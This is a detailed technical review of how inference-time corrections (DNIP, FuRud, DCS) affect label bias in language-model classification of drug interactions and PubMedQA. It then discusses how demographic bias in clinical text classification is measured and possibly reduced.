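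| *Always the most common class* | *82.9* | *40.0* | *55.2* | *66.7* |

Batch calibration, the only one of the four that needs no labels, did little for accuracy. On PubMedQA, however, it left recall more even across classes than DNIP or DCS did, and its results varied much less between runs. Its COBias of 26.2 with three classes means that the highest and lowest recalls were 39 points apart on average. With accuracy at 55.5%, the lowest recall must have averaged at least 16%, whereas DNIP, fitted on 950 labelled questions, reached only 13% for "maybe".

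Lin and colleagues argue that corrections of this kind work with any starting prompt. On average, they did help with every starting prompt, but the results still depended heavily on which one was used. For DCS, the class recalls imply DDI accuracies of 33%, 57% and 69% in the three runs, which differed in a single solved example. On PubMedQA, DNIP raised the standard deviation of accuracy from 3 to 14 percentage points.

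The next table gives accuracy and COBias in the other settings. The FuRud figures for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B are from the 2025 paper.

| Model and examples | Task | Uncorrected | DNIP | FuRud | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, five | DDI | 34.1 / 44.4 | 54.1 / 16.5 | 40.3 / 19.1 | 57.1 / 21.0 |
| | PubMedQA | 70.4 / 52.2 | 59.9 / 9.6 | 64.3 / 25.1 | 71.4 / 43.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, one per class | DDI | 9.7 / 39.7 | 43.6 / 12.5 | 61.7 / 28.9 | 62.4 / 28.6 |
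| | PubMedQA | 52.3 / 20.9 | 55.3 / 8.7 | 59.7 / 18.8 | 60.3 / 17.9 |
| Llama-2-70B, one | DDI | 8.8 / 36.0 | 52.5 / 16.4 | 60.0 / 25.2 | 63.7 / 24.3 |
| | PubMedQA | 74.5 / 61.5 | 67.5 / 25.7 | 76.1 / 49.7 | 76.2 / 49.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, one | DDI | 6.7 / 41.4 | 44.5 / 11.6 | 54.4 / 16.9 | – |
| | PubMedQA | 40.3 / 40.9 | 62.7 / 35.4 | 55.7 / 21.8 | – |
| GPT-2-XL, one | DDI | 14.5 / 40.7 | 43.9 / 17.0 | 53.2 / 23.1 | – |
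| | PubMedQA | 55.2 / 59.4 | 57.1 / 29.8 | 48.4 / 17.6 | – |

DNIP usually gave the most even recall, and DCS usually gave the highest accuracy. DCS never lowered average accuracy on these two datasets. On PubMedQA, DNIP lowered it by 10.5 points with five examples and by 7 points for Llama-2-70B, and FuRud lowered it by 7 points for GPT-2-XL.

The corrections didn't close the gap between biomedical and general text. With one example in the prompt, Llama-2-13B's COBias after DCS averaged 25.8 on the two biomedical tasks and 10.7 on the five general ones. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 36.8 and 14.3.

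### What happened to each class on DDI

Average accuracy does not show which classes improved and which got worse. The table gives the percentage recall for each class with one example in the prompt, averaged over the three runs.

| Class | 13B, uncorrected | 13B, DNIP | 13B, DCS | 70B, uncorrected | 70B, DCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 42.1 | 58.4 | 3.1 | 71.3 |
| effect | 30.7 | 31.6 | 27.2 | 71.8 | 24.7 |
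| mechanism | 61.5 | 32.8 | 24.5 | 4.2 | 28.5 |
| advice | 24.1 | 33.9 | 25.8 | 19.9 | 22.1 |
| int | 43.5 | 31.6 | 25.0 | 44.8 | 38.9 |
| *Average of the five* | *32.0* | *34.4* | *32.2* | *28.8* | *37.1* |

DNIP raised Llama-2-13B's recall for "none" from 0% to 42%, but it cut recall for "mechanism" from 62% to 33% and for "int" from 44% to 32%. Recall for "advice" rose ten points, and recall for "effect" barely changed. Recall for all four interaction types ended up close to a third. This is partly levelling down, which means making classes more equal by lowering recall for the ones that had done better. Of the 979 true interactions in the test set, the model assigned the right type to about 391 before DNIP and about 318 after.

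DCS had a similar effect on Llama-2-70B. Recall for "effect" fell in all three runs, from 87% to 34%, from 64% to 24% and from 64% to 16%. Recall for "int" fell in two runs and rose in the other. Recall for "mechanism" rose in every run, but the number of interactions assigned the right type still fell from about 358 to 261.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. The uncorrected models labelled nearly every pair as an interaction, so they did not have to distinguish interactions from null pairs. A correction that makes a model answer "none" will also give that answer to some real interactions. Average recall accounts for this because it also includes the null pairs that the model labels correctly.

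Llama-2-70B's average recall rose from 28.8% to 37.1%, where a classifier that ignored the text would score 20%. Llama-2-13B's average recall hardly changed. DCS raised it only from 32.0% to 32.2%, although accuracy rose from 7% to 53%, and DNIP raised it by 2.4 points. Almost all of the extra accuracy came from moving answers to the class that makes up 83% of the test set.

The three DCS runs of Llama-2-13B differ so much that their average describes none of them well. In the first run, the uncorrected model answered "mechanism" almost every time, and DCS raised average recall from 20% to 33%. The label probabilities must therefore have contained information about the text that the model's answers did not show, and DCS recovered some of it. In the second run, DCS raised average recall from 30% to 40%.

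In the third run, the correction made the model much worse at identifying interaction types. Before correction, the model had its best average recall, 46%, because it separated "mechanism" and "int" well from the other classes. DCS lowered the average to 24%, close to what a classifier would get by ignoring the text, and the number of interactions given the right type fell from 463 to 97. Yet accuracy rose from about 8% to 69%, and COBias fell from 52 to 31.

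By the target that DCS optimises, this run was a success, because nothing in that target directly rewards high average recall.

An experiment with DNIP gave a similar result. With its usual target, COBias, DNIP had an average recall of 34.4% on DDI. Replacing COBias with a penalty for each class's most frequent wrong label raised this to 39.2%, but accuracy was only 22% and recall was very uneven, ranging from 13% for "effect" to 86% for "advice". The correction that made recall most even on this dataset therefore did not separate the classes best.

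Lin and colleagues emphasise that, with one example per class in the prompt, DCS raised recall for the null class, "none", from 0% to 73%, 0% to 46% and 2% to 93%. They don't report recall for the interaction types in this setting, but it can be inferred from the overall accuracies. Llama-2-13B gave the right type to about half of the true interactions before correction and to between a fifth and a quarter after DCS.

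With five examples, DNIP brought the three DDI runs close together in accuracy, and none can have scored above about 60%. Accuracy therefore fell by at least 20 points in the run where the uncorrected model had apparently answered "none" nearly every time, but that run's high score before correction had not come from identifying interactions.

### "Maybe" and lower accuracy on PubMedQA

On PubMedQA, DNIP mainly changed Llama-2-13B's answers from "no" to "yes". The table shows the recall for each class, in per cent, with one in-context example. It covers DNIP fitted to COBias and to the single-pair version, which compares each class only with its most frequent wrong label.

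| | yes | no | maybe | Accuracy | COBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 42.2 | 93.7 | 1.8 | 55.1 | 61.2 |
| DNIP, COBias | 74.4 | 61.1 | 12.7 | 63.1 | 41.1 |
| DNIP, single-pair COBias | 56.9 | 51.5 | 32.7 | 52.4 | 16.1 |

"Yes" is the most common correct answer, so shifting answers toward it raised accuracy. Of the 55 questions whose correct answer is "maybe", the number answered correctly rose from one to about seven. With the single-pair target it rose to about 18, but overall accuracy fell below the 55.2% achieved by always answering "yes".

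With five examples in the prompt, DNIP lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 59.9%, which is about 52 more wrong answers in a test set of 500. It also cut COBias from 52.2 to 9.6. This puts the highest and lowest recalls about 14 points apart, so every class must have had an average recall of at least 45%. Before the correction, the lowest average recall was at most 22%, probably for "maybe". Someone who needs to find unsettled questions might accept the extra errors, but the uncorrected model is better for someone who mainly wants correct yes or no answers.

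When Lin and colleagues fitted DCS to the error rate alone, Llama-2-13B with five examples reached 76.7% accuracy, about the same as GPT-4 and GPT-5 with five examples. But its COBias was 58.8, the same as with one example, so it almost certainly still neglected "maybe".

### How many labelled cases a correction needs

DNIP helps even with ten labelled cases, but adding more doesn't steadily improve both accuracy and COBias. The table shows both measures after DNIP, with one example in the prompt.

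| Labelled cases | DDI, Llama-2-13B | DDI, Llama-2-7B | PubMedQA, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uncorrected) | 7.2 / 45.6 | 6.7 / 41.4 | 55.1 / 61.2 |
| 10 | 18.7 / 30.0 | 31.7 / 26.7 | 59.6 / 35.3 |
| 100 | 22.2 / 17.3 | 44.9 / 21.0 | 56.9 / 25.8 |
| 500 | 48.2 / 28.0 | 69.3 / 34.5 | 62.2 / 40.4 |
| 1,000 | 52.0 / 25.0 | 56.5 / 29.5 | – |
| All (9,500 or 950) | 40.4 / 7.5 | 44.5 / 11.6 | 63.1 / 41.1 |

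On DDI, going from 1,000 to 9,500 labelled pairs lowered accuracy by about 12 points for both models but made recall far more even. On PubMedQA, recall was most even with 100 labelled questions, and adding more raised accuracy but made recall less even. In both cases, the extra labels mostly changed how the correction balanced accuracy and even recall.

Results also vary by chance, particularly with few labels. Even with 500 pairs, the standard deviation of Llama-2-13B's accuracy across the three runs was 27 points. A team that fitted DNIP to a few hundred DDI pairs could therefore get a result far from the averages in the table.

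The PubMedQA test questions may also overlap with those used to fit and tune the corrections. The dataset has only 1,000 expert-labelled questions, 500 of which are the standard test set, but Lin and colleagues list 1,000 questions for fitting and tuning and another 500 for testing. If the two sets don't overlap, some of the questions must have come from elsewhere, such as the much larger part of PubMedQA with automatically generated labels. An overlap would probably not inflate DNIP's scores by much, because three weights can't store 500 answers, but the results would not come only from new questions.

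### Why FuRud has two very different scores on DDI

The 2024 paper that introduced FuRud reports 69.3% for Llama-2-13B on DDI with one example in the prompt. The 2025 paper on DCS reports 29.4% for the same method, model, dataset and number of examples. Neither paper explains the difference.

The two papers probably had the same starting point, because they report identical averages for the uncorrected model and for DNIP. Both also describe 19 functions to choose from. FuRud's scores on the other six tasks differ by less than three points between the papers, so a programming error affecting all tasks is unlikely in either one.

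The most plausible explanation is a different balance between accuracy and even recall. COBias was 36.8 in the first paper and 11.8 in the second, so the lower accuracy came with much more even recall. Lin and You tuned the weights on FuRud's goals separately for each dataset, using a small development set. For DDI, that set has 500 pairs and must include very few "int" pairs, so retuning could easily produce different weights. Changing the balance can have a large effect. On Llama-2-7B, DNIP scored 69.3% with a COBias of 34.5 when fitted on 500 pairs, and 44.5% with a COBias of 11.6 when fitted on 9,500.

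This single result changes which method looks best. In the 2024 paper, FuRud beat DNIP on average accuracy over seven tasks, 72.0% to 69.2%. Without DDI, DNIP would have been ahead, 74.0% to 72.4%. In the 2025 paper, DCS beats FuRud, 72.2% to 67.2%, but it would lead FuRud's original 72.0% by only 0.2 points. An accuracy score on DDI means little without its COBias and class recalls, and the papers don't give FuRud's recalls for this dataset.

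### Would the labels be better spent on fine-tuning?

In *Error-Aware Curriculum Learning for Biomedical Relation Classification*, Chakraborty, Sarkar and Goyal (2025) collected F1 scores on DDI for a range of methods. Small models trained on biomedical text scored 79% (BioBERT), 82% (PubMedBERT) and 83% (BioLinkBERT). Their own method reached 96%. It trains a small model on sentences that larger models have rewritten or annotated, starting with the easy ones.

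The list is a rough guide, since most of the scores come from other papers. It shows 92% for Llama-2-13B, although Chakraborty and colleagues describe such models as lacking supervision on the task, and 77% for GPT-4 without examples. Chen and colleagues measured macro-F1 scores of only 0.62 for Llama-2-13B after fine-tuning and 0.30 for GPT-4 without examples. A different way of averaging is unlikely to explain gaps that large. The small models' scores are easier to believe because they are close to the 0.79 that Chen and colleagues cite for the best earlier fine-tuned system.

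F1 and accuracy aren't comparable, but the class recalls set an upper limit on the F1 of a corrected model. After DCS, Llama-2-70B gave the right type to about 261 of the 979 interactions and labelled about 1,358 null pairs as interactions. Suppose it made no other false positives, so that it labelled every remaining interaction "none". Micro-F1 without the null class would then be

$$\frac{2 \times 261}{979 + 261 + 1358} = 0.20$$

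Any confusion between interaction types would lower this further. For Llama-2-13B with DNIP, the same calculation gives at most 0.16.

Fine-tuning can do better than these corrections with far fewer labels. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues trained small models on only 100 labelled DDI cases, PubMedBERT scored 0.32 and RoBERTa-large 0.38. RoBERTa-large's score was nearly twice the highest that the corrected Llama-2-70B could have reached, with about one-hundredth of the labels. Fine-tuning also did better on PubMedQA, though by a smaller margin. Llama-2-13B reached 80% after fine-tuning, compared with 63% after DNIP or DCS with one example and 71% after DCS with five.

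This comparison puts the corrections at a disadvantage because Llama-2 was so weak at DDI without them. A stronger model's label probabilities would give a correction more useful information, but such a model may also need less correcting. GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.787 on DDI with five examples and no correction. For a team that can't train a model, switching to a newer one is likely to help much more than adjusting the probabilities of an old one.

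### Replications, clinical notes and newer models

No independent group appears to have repeated the DNIP, FuRud or DCS experiments on DDI or PubMedQA, and no one seems to have tested these three methods on other biomedical datasets, on clinical notes, or on a model released after Llama-2. The closest independent result on DDI is the earlier test in which contextual calibration raised GPT-3's F1 by about two points.

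Some evidence comes from newer models tested outside medicine. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) corrects the label scores of two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction with three possible answers. To exclude easy cases, the researchers kept only the items that a simple word-counting classifier got wrong. With the correction fitted on 25 labelled examples, the models reached 62% and 64% accuracy on these items, compared with 33% for guessing.

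The researchers also shuffled the corrected predictions among the items, keeping the number of times each label appeared. With the correction fitted on 1,000 labelled examples, the real predictions beat the shuffled ones by 29 and 31 percentage points, so the gain didn't come merely from using each label the right number of times. This check would have been useful on DDI, where much of the gain in accuracy did come from using "none" more often.

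Qwen3.5's label scores therefore still contained information that its uncorrected predictions did not reflect, and a small labelled set was enough to recover it. This makes such corrections worth testing on recent open models in medicine. But ProofWriter has three classes and no equivalent of DDI's dominant null class, which caused most of the difficulty for Llama-2.

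## Do errors differ between patient groups, and can inference-time methods narrow the gap?

A patient's stated race or sex can change how a language model labels an otherwise identical text, especially when the clinical details are ambiguous. How much error rates differ between groups of real patients is less certain. In the main study of hospital notes, prompted models had smaller gaps between groups than fine-tuned models, but some groups were too small to compare reliably. There is still no good evidence that an inference-time correction narrows these gaps on clinical text.

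### Two ways to test for group bias

One test is to run a classifier on real patients' records and compare its error rates between groups. The researcher needs each record's correct label and the patient's sex, age or race.

Comparing error rates between patient groups measures the gap that patients would experience, whatever its cause. It can't separate the possible causes. The model may react to a patient's race, but doctors may also write vaguer notes about some patients, or one group may have more borderline cases. The comparison also relies on the reference labels, so if the annotators missed the same cases in women as the model did, the gap won't appear.

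Small groups are the main practical obstacle. If a model's recall is r and a group has n true cases, the measured recall has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

With a recall of 85% and 70 true cases, that is about 4 percentage points, so chance alone can produce a sizeable gap.

The other test is a demographic swap. The researcher takes one text, changes only the stated demographics, such as "Black woman" to "White woman", and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, and the model answers consistently when given the same text twice, the swapped words must have caused the change. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* that the test can't show why the model responded to those words. The test doesn't require correct labels, so it also works on ambiguous cases. But a changed answer isn't always a mistake,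 since some diseases are more common in one sex or population. Real patients' records also differ in far more than the one or two words the test changes.

A swap test and a comparison of recall between groups can disagree. Suppose adding the word "female" to 100 true cases changes 20 labels, ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. A swap test would detect these changes, but recall stays the same. A model that ignores every demographic word will pass a swap test, but it may still miss more women than men if it recognises a disease mainly by the symptoms that men report.

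### Stigmatising language in hospital notes

*Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) compared error rates on real notes. The task was to decide whether a sentence portrays a patient's behaviour negatively. For example, clinicians can use "noncompliant" to blame the patient or to describe a problem neutrally. The data were 5,043 sentences from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, each containing a word that often carries stigma. Annotators had marked 64% of the sentences as stigmatising.

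The researchers prompted five open models with up to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using zero, four, eight or 16 examples per class. They also fine-tuned five smaller BERT-type models on 3,543 sentences. The best prompted model, Llama-3 with 32 examples in total, reached an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the best fine-tuned model, RoBERTa. Llama-3's recall was 3 points higher than RoBERTa's, but its precision was 9 points lower.

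The table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points, averaged over the five models of each kind. For sex, the gap is the difference between men and women. For age and race, it is the largest distance between any group and the median group. A false positive is a neutral sentence that a model marks as stigmatising.

| Method | Recall gap: sex | Recall gap: age | Recall gap: race | False-positive gap: sex | False-positive gap: age | False-positive gap: race |
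|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 3.7 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Prompted, no examples | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Four per class | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Eight per class | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 16 per class | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Every gap was larger for the fine-tuned models. The largest was RoBERTa's 10.8-point recall gap between age groups. Adding examples to the prompt made almost no difference.

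The results for race are hard to interpret. Only 125 sentences were about Asian patients, and 69 of those were stigmatising. If a model's true recall were 85% for every race, its measured recall for Asian patients would still be off by 3 points or more about half the time. The fine-tuned models' average race gap of 4.6 points could therefore be mostly due to chance. The prompted models' race gaps are puzzlingly small. All 20 of them (five models in four settings) were 1.5 points or less, smaller than chance would normally produce even for a perfectly fair model. The researchers tested overall performance on ten random splits of the data, but reshuffling the same sentences doesn't add patients. They compared the gaps without confidence intervals.

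The age gap is harder to attribute to chance, because the smallest age group had 303 stigmatising sentences and all five fine-tuned models had a recall gap of at least 5 points.

Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models absorb imbalances in their training data, whereas prompted models rely on the context in the prompt. That is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The two sets of models also differed in size and original training, and the researchers didn't fine-tune Llama-3 or Gemma-2.

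The study also provides little evidence about how mentioning a patient's race affects a model's output, because the models were given one sentence with up to 15 tokens on either side, which will seldom mention race. Any gap between racial groups would have come mainly from differences in how clinicians write about patients.

### What happens when the text states race and sex

Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, found that demographic details affected ChatGPT more than they affected fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5 with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The task was to label sentences that mention employment, housing, transport, parenthood, relationships or social support.

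The researchers couldn't send hospital notes to ChatGPT, so they used artificial sentences that GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-4 then added a race or ethnicity and usually a gender to each one, for example changing "widower" to "Hispanic widower", and people checked the results. The table shows how often the predicted labels changed.

| Task | Sentence pairs | ChatGPT | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
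| Any social factor | 419 | 21.5% | 14.3% |
| Only factors that may call for support | 253 | 18.2% | 9.9% |

Both differences between the models were statistically significant. On the first task, ChatGPT also changed its labels significantly more often when the added gender was female than when it was male. No other difference between demographic groups was significant for either model.

These percentages measure how sensitive a model is to added words, not whether it treats groups unequally. A model that changes its labels equally often for every group, with changes no more harmful to one group than another, is unstable but not biased between groups. Adding an irrelevant word, such as "tall", would have been a useful control. Without it, we can't tell how many labels would have changed after any edit. ChatGPT's labels changed most often on sentences about social support (27 of 48). GPT-3.5's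 F1 on that category was only 0.49 to 0.61, so many of its answers there were probably uncertain to begin with.

The stigma study found that prompted models made errors at similar rates across groups, while Guevara and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers were more sensitive to demographic words. These findings don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things and used different models, tasks and texts.

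Testing the same model before and after fine-tuning is a better way to compare prompting with fine-tuning. *mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) did this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using two yes/no tasks built from MIMIC-IV: whether an emergency patient needs immediate treatment, and whether a hospital patient should get opioid painkillers. Each case had 12 versions that combined four races with three genders (male, female and intersex), and one version without race or gender.

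The mFARM score combines five measures of how much the model's probabilities differ between versions. A score of 1 means the tests detected no difference. Half of the cases in each task had the answer "yes", so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | mFARM before | mFARM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | BioLlama-3 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
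| Triage | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Triage | Mistral | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Triage | BioMistral | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Opioids | BioLlama-3 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Opioids | Qwen | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Opioids | Mistral | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Opioids | BioMistral | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy in all eight cases, but the fairness score rose in four, fell in three and barely changed in one. These results don't support Adappanavar and colleagues' description of accuracy and fairness as mutually reinforcing. Their first comparison lists Mistral's triage score before fine-tuning as 0.716, but two later tables give 0.916. The table above uses 0.916 because only that figure fits their combined score of accuracy and fairness.

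Fairness scores, including Mistral's 0.92, need to be read alongside accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the models often gave the same answer to almost every case. A model that recommends emergency treatment for every patient treats all groups identically, but it can't help with triage.

A low mFARM score doesn't necessarily mean that patients would get different treatment, either. Two of the five measures use an effect size that counts how often one probability is higher than another:

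$$\delta = \frac{\left|\text{number of cases where it is higher} - \text{number where it is lower}\right|}{\text{number of cases}}$$

If adding "Black" raised every probability by 0.001, this effect size would be 1, its maximum, although hardly any decision would change.

### Ambiguous cases

Demographic details influence a model more when the rest of the text is less informative. McCalla and colleagues showed this with short patient descriptions, half of them clear cases of anorexia and half deliberately ambiguous. Each description began with the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age group, income, English proficiency and place of residence. The researchers asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, for the most likely diagnosis, with no solved examples in the prompt.

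The models diagnosed anorexia almost every time in the clear cases, regardless of the patient's demographics, but their answers varied widely in the ambiguous cases. The table shows the share of answers naming each diagnosis. "Latine" is the study's gender-neutral term for Latino and Latina patients. The depression figure for Asian patients is derived from the study's other averages.

| Stated group | Anorexia | Depression |
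|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62.0% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71.0% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% |
| Men | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Women | 17.5% | 37.4% |

All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients. The study describes Black patients as over six times more likely to get this diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. The percentage of Black patients diagnosed with depression was 2.5 times the percentage of White patients.

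The overall gap between Black and White patients came entirely from women, because the models diagnosed depression less often in Black men than in White men. They never diagnosed it in White women, in 720 answers, so the average for White patients implies a rate of about half for White men. The study's odds ratios imply rates of roughly a third for Black men and nine in ten for Black women.

Such an extreme pattern across ten models is surprising if only a word or two changed. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text within each matched pair was identical. They have published all the descriptions, which are worth checking for anything else that varied with race and sex.

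The ambiguous cases have no correct answer, so the study measures inconsistent treatment and can't show which group would have more errors. But it shows that a test limited to textbook cases can miss this kind of bias completely.

The mFARM results fit the same pattern. With the full clinical record, the untuned models' fairness scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.92. When the prompt contained only the patient's main complaint and age, with or without race and gender, no score exceeded 0.33. Qwen's triage score fell to 0, which happens when any of the five measures is 0, because they are multiplied together.

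General text shows a similar effect. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested models on sentences in which a pronoun refers to a person with a certain occupation. Four open models, including Llama 3 70B, were usually more biased on ambiguous sentences than on unambiguous ones. This was usually true of Llama 3 8B even when the prompt included three solved examples: one that matched a gender stereotype, one that contradicted it, and an ambiguous one with the answer "Unknown".

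Including more of the clinical record is therefore a promising way to reduce group bias without changing the model. But more detail did not always help. Qwen's triage score was higher with a moderate amount of information (0.78) than with the full record (0.69). In an emergency department, the additional information may also not exist yet.

### Equal recall across labels can create a gap between groups

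Corrections for label bias usually apply the same adjustment to every patient. With two classes, for example, DNIP sets one cut-off for everyone, which can make recall more even across labels but less even across patient groups.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to classify 400 radiology reports by whether the patient needs another scan. Half of the reports are about men and half about women, and half of the patients in each group need another scan. The model assigns the label "scan needed" too often, so a researcher raises the probability cut-off for that label from 50% to 70%.

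| | Cut-off 50% | Cut-off 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Men who need a scan, correctly labelled | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Women who need a scan, correctly labelled | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Men who don't need one, correctly labelled | 55 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Women who don't need one, correctly labelled | 55 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 80% |
| COBias | 40 | 0 |

At the lower cut-off, recall is 95% for "scan needed" and 55% for "no scan needed", for both men and women. At the higher cut-off, recall is 80% for both labels, so COBias falls to 0, and accuracy rises by 5 points. But the classifier now misses 30 women who need a scan and only 10 men. This happens because the model gave more of the women a probability between 50% and 70%, which may be because radiologists had described their findings more tentatively.

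A new cut-off may instead narrow an existing gap between groups. Only separate results for each group can show whether it does. The published tests of DNIP, FuRud and DCS can't provide these results because the benchmark texts aren't linked to patients.

A separate cut-off for each group could restore equal recall. The hospital would need to know each patient's group and have enough labelled cases from every group. With five classes, four racial groups and two sexes, there are 40 combinations, so 100 cases of each would mean 4,000 labelled texts. Using a patient's race or sex to choose the cut-off may also raise questions under discrimination law.

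Equal error rates would not make the predictions equally reliable for every group. In the stigma dataset, annotators marked 71.5% of the sentences about Black patients and 55.2% of those about Asian patients as stigmatising. If a classifier had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, its precision would be 92% for Black patients and 85% for Asian patients. A correction generally can't equalise recall, false-positive rates and precision at once when prevalence differs between groups.

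### Choosing examples with patient groups in mind

The examples in a prompt can affect group bias as well as label bias. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Amplifier*, found that examples chosen for high accuracy don't necessarily give low gender or race bias, and that the choice of examples can amplify a model's existing bias. This matters for methods such as Delta-KNN, which choose examples to improve accuracy. Their proposed remedy requires prompt tuning, which trains an extra input for the model rather than only changing the wording or the examples. Their results don't show that it works on clinical notes.

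A simpler option is to balance the examples across patient groups. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this on medical images, using models that accept both images and text. Their method, FADS, first sorts the labelled cases into clusters of similar cases. It keeps the clusters in which each combination of group and diagnosis, such as women with the disease, is about equally common. For each new patient, it then picks equal numbers of the most similar cases from every combination.

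The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on detecting glaucoma in eye images. Each gap is the highest patient-group accuracy minus the lowest, in percentage points. Each prompt had eight examples, except in the first row.

| Examples | Accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 5.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Random | 65.0% | 4.1 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
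| Most similar | 65.3% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| From different clusters | 64.7% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 6.1 |
| FADS | 66.4% | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

FADS had the smallest average gap, but it was only 0.3 points smaller than the gap with random examples, a difference far too small to matter with 1,000 test patients. FADS also had a larger race gap than random examples did. Most of the improvement over a prompt without examples came from including any examples.

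Even that small lead is uncertain, because at least one of two tables in the paper must have the methods in the wrong rows. The second table lists FADS with eight examples at 65.3% accuracy, a gender gap of 3.21 and a race gap of 4.15, which are exactly the main table's figures for the most similar examples. The second table's figures for similar examples match the main table's accuracy and gaps for random ones.

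Li and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.67 between the imbalance of the examples and the size of the accuracy gap. The examples were most unbalanced for ethnicity, where one group dominates the data. Accuracy estimates for rare groups are noisy, which tends to enlarge the measured gap however researchers choose the examples.

The method would be easy to adapt to clinical notes, since it needs only labelled texts and the patients' demographics. Balancing several traits at once would still be hard. Two diagnoses, two sexes and four racial groups make 16 combinations, so a prompt with one example of each would need 16 notes. If these were long discharge summaries, the prompt could be expensive to run or too long for the model to process.

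### Step-by-step reasoning

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking a model to reason step by step reduces group bias. The researchers wrote eight versions of each of 286 published diagnostic puzzles, covering four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to name the disease in two conditions, one with a written description of the scans and one with the images themselves.

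The researchers used three prompts, none of which included solved examples. The basic prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis, the second told the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and the third told it to think step by step. The researchers then compared accuracy between groups, making 96 comparisons for each prompt.

| Prompt | Significant differences | Expected by chance | Average race gap |
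|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | about 5 | 1.9 points |
| Repeat ten times | 4 | about 5 | 1.6 points |
| Step by step | 0 | about 5 | 1.5 points |

The last column is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among the four racial groups, calculated from the study's results and averaged over models, sexes and input types.

The evidence from Horiuchi and colleagues does not securely support their conclusions that the models are biased and that step-by-step prompts may help. They made 288 comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests, and 14 were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. With written descriptions, the condition closest to text classification, only 6 of 144 comparisons were significant, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

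The drop from ten significant differences to none is weaker evidence of a smaller gap than it appears. Finding none in 96 would be unlikely if the comparisons were independent, but one unusually low or high accuracy figure enters several of them and can make them all significant together. The average race gap fell by only 0.4 points, and for GPT-5 with written descriptions it was slightly larger with the step-by-step prompt than with the basic one. GPT-5 already reasons before it answers, so telling it to do so may change little.

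Stating a patient's race or sex had little effect on how often the models solved these puzzles, which include detailed findings. But the puzzles have definite answers and have been online for years, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. The result doesn't conflict with the large shifts on ambiguous psychiatric cases, and it doesn't show whether reasoning would reduce them. The psychiatric study gives some reason to doubt that it would, since DeepSeek's reasoning model also diagnosed depression more often in Black patients.

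### Correcting probabilities and activations

Another approach is to correct the model's probabilities separately for each demographic group. CALIN, which Shen, Szeto and colleagues proposed at the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging, does this at inference time. It estimates the adjustment needed for the whole population, then refines that estimate for each group.

The researchers tested CALIN on eye images, photographs of skin lesions and chest X-rays, with a few solved examples in the models' prompts. They report fairer confidence scores and higher overall accuracy. CALIN aims for calibration in every group, meaning that stated confidence matches accuracy. This doesn't guarantee equal recall, because a model can be well calibrated for two groups and still miss more cases in one of them.

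CALIN's basic idea doesn't depend on images, so researchers could apply it to any text classifier that provides label probabilities. No one seems to have published a test of it on clinical notes. Such a test would be limited by the same shortage of labelled cases as separate cut-offs.

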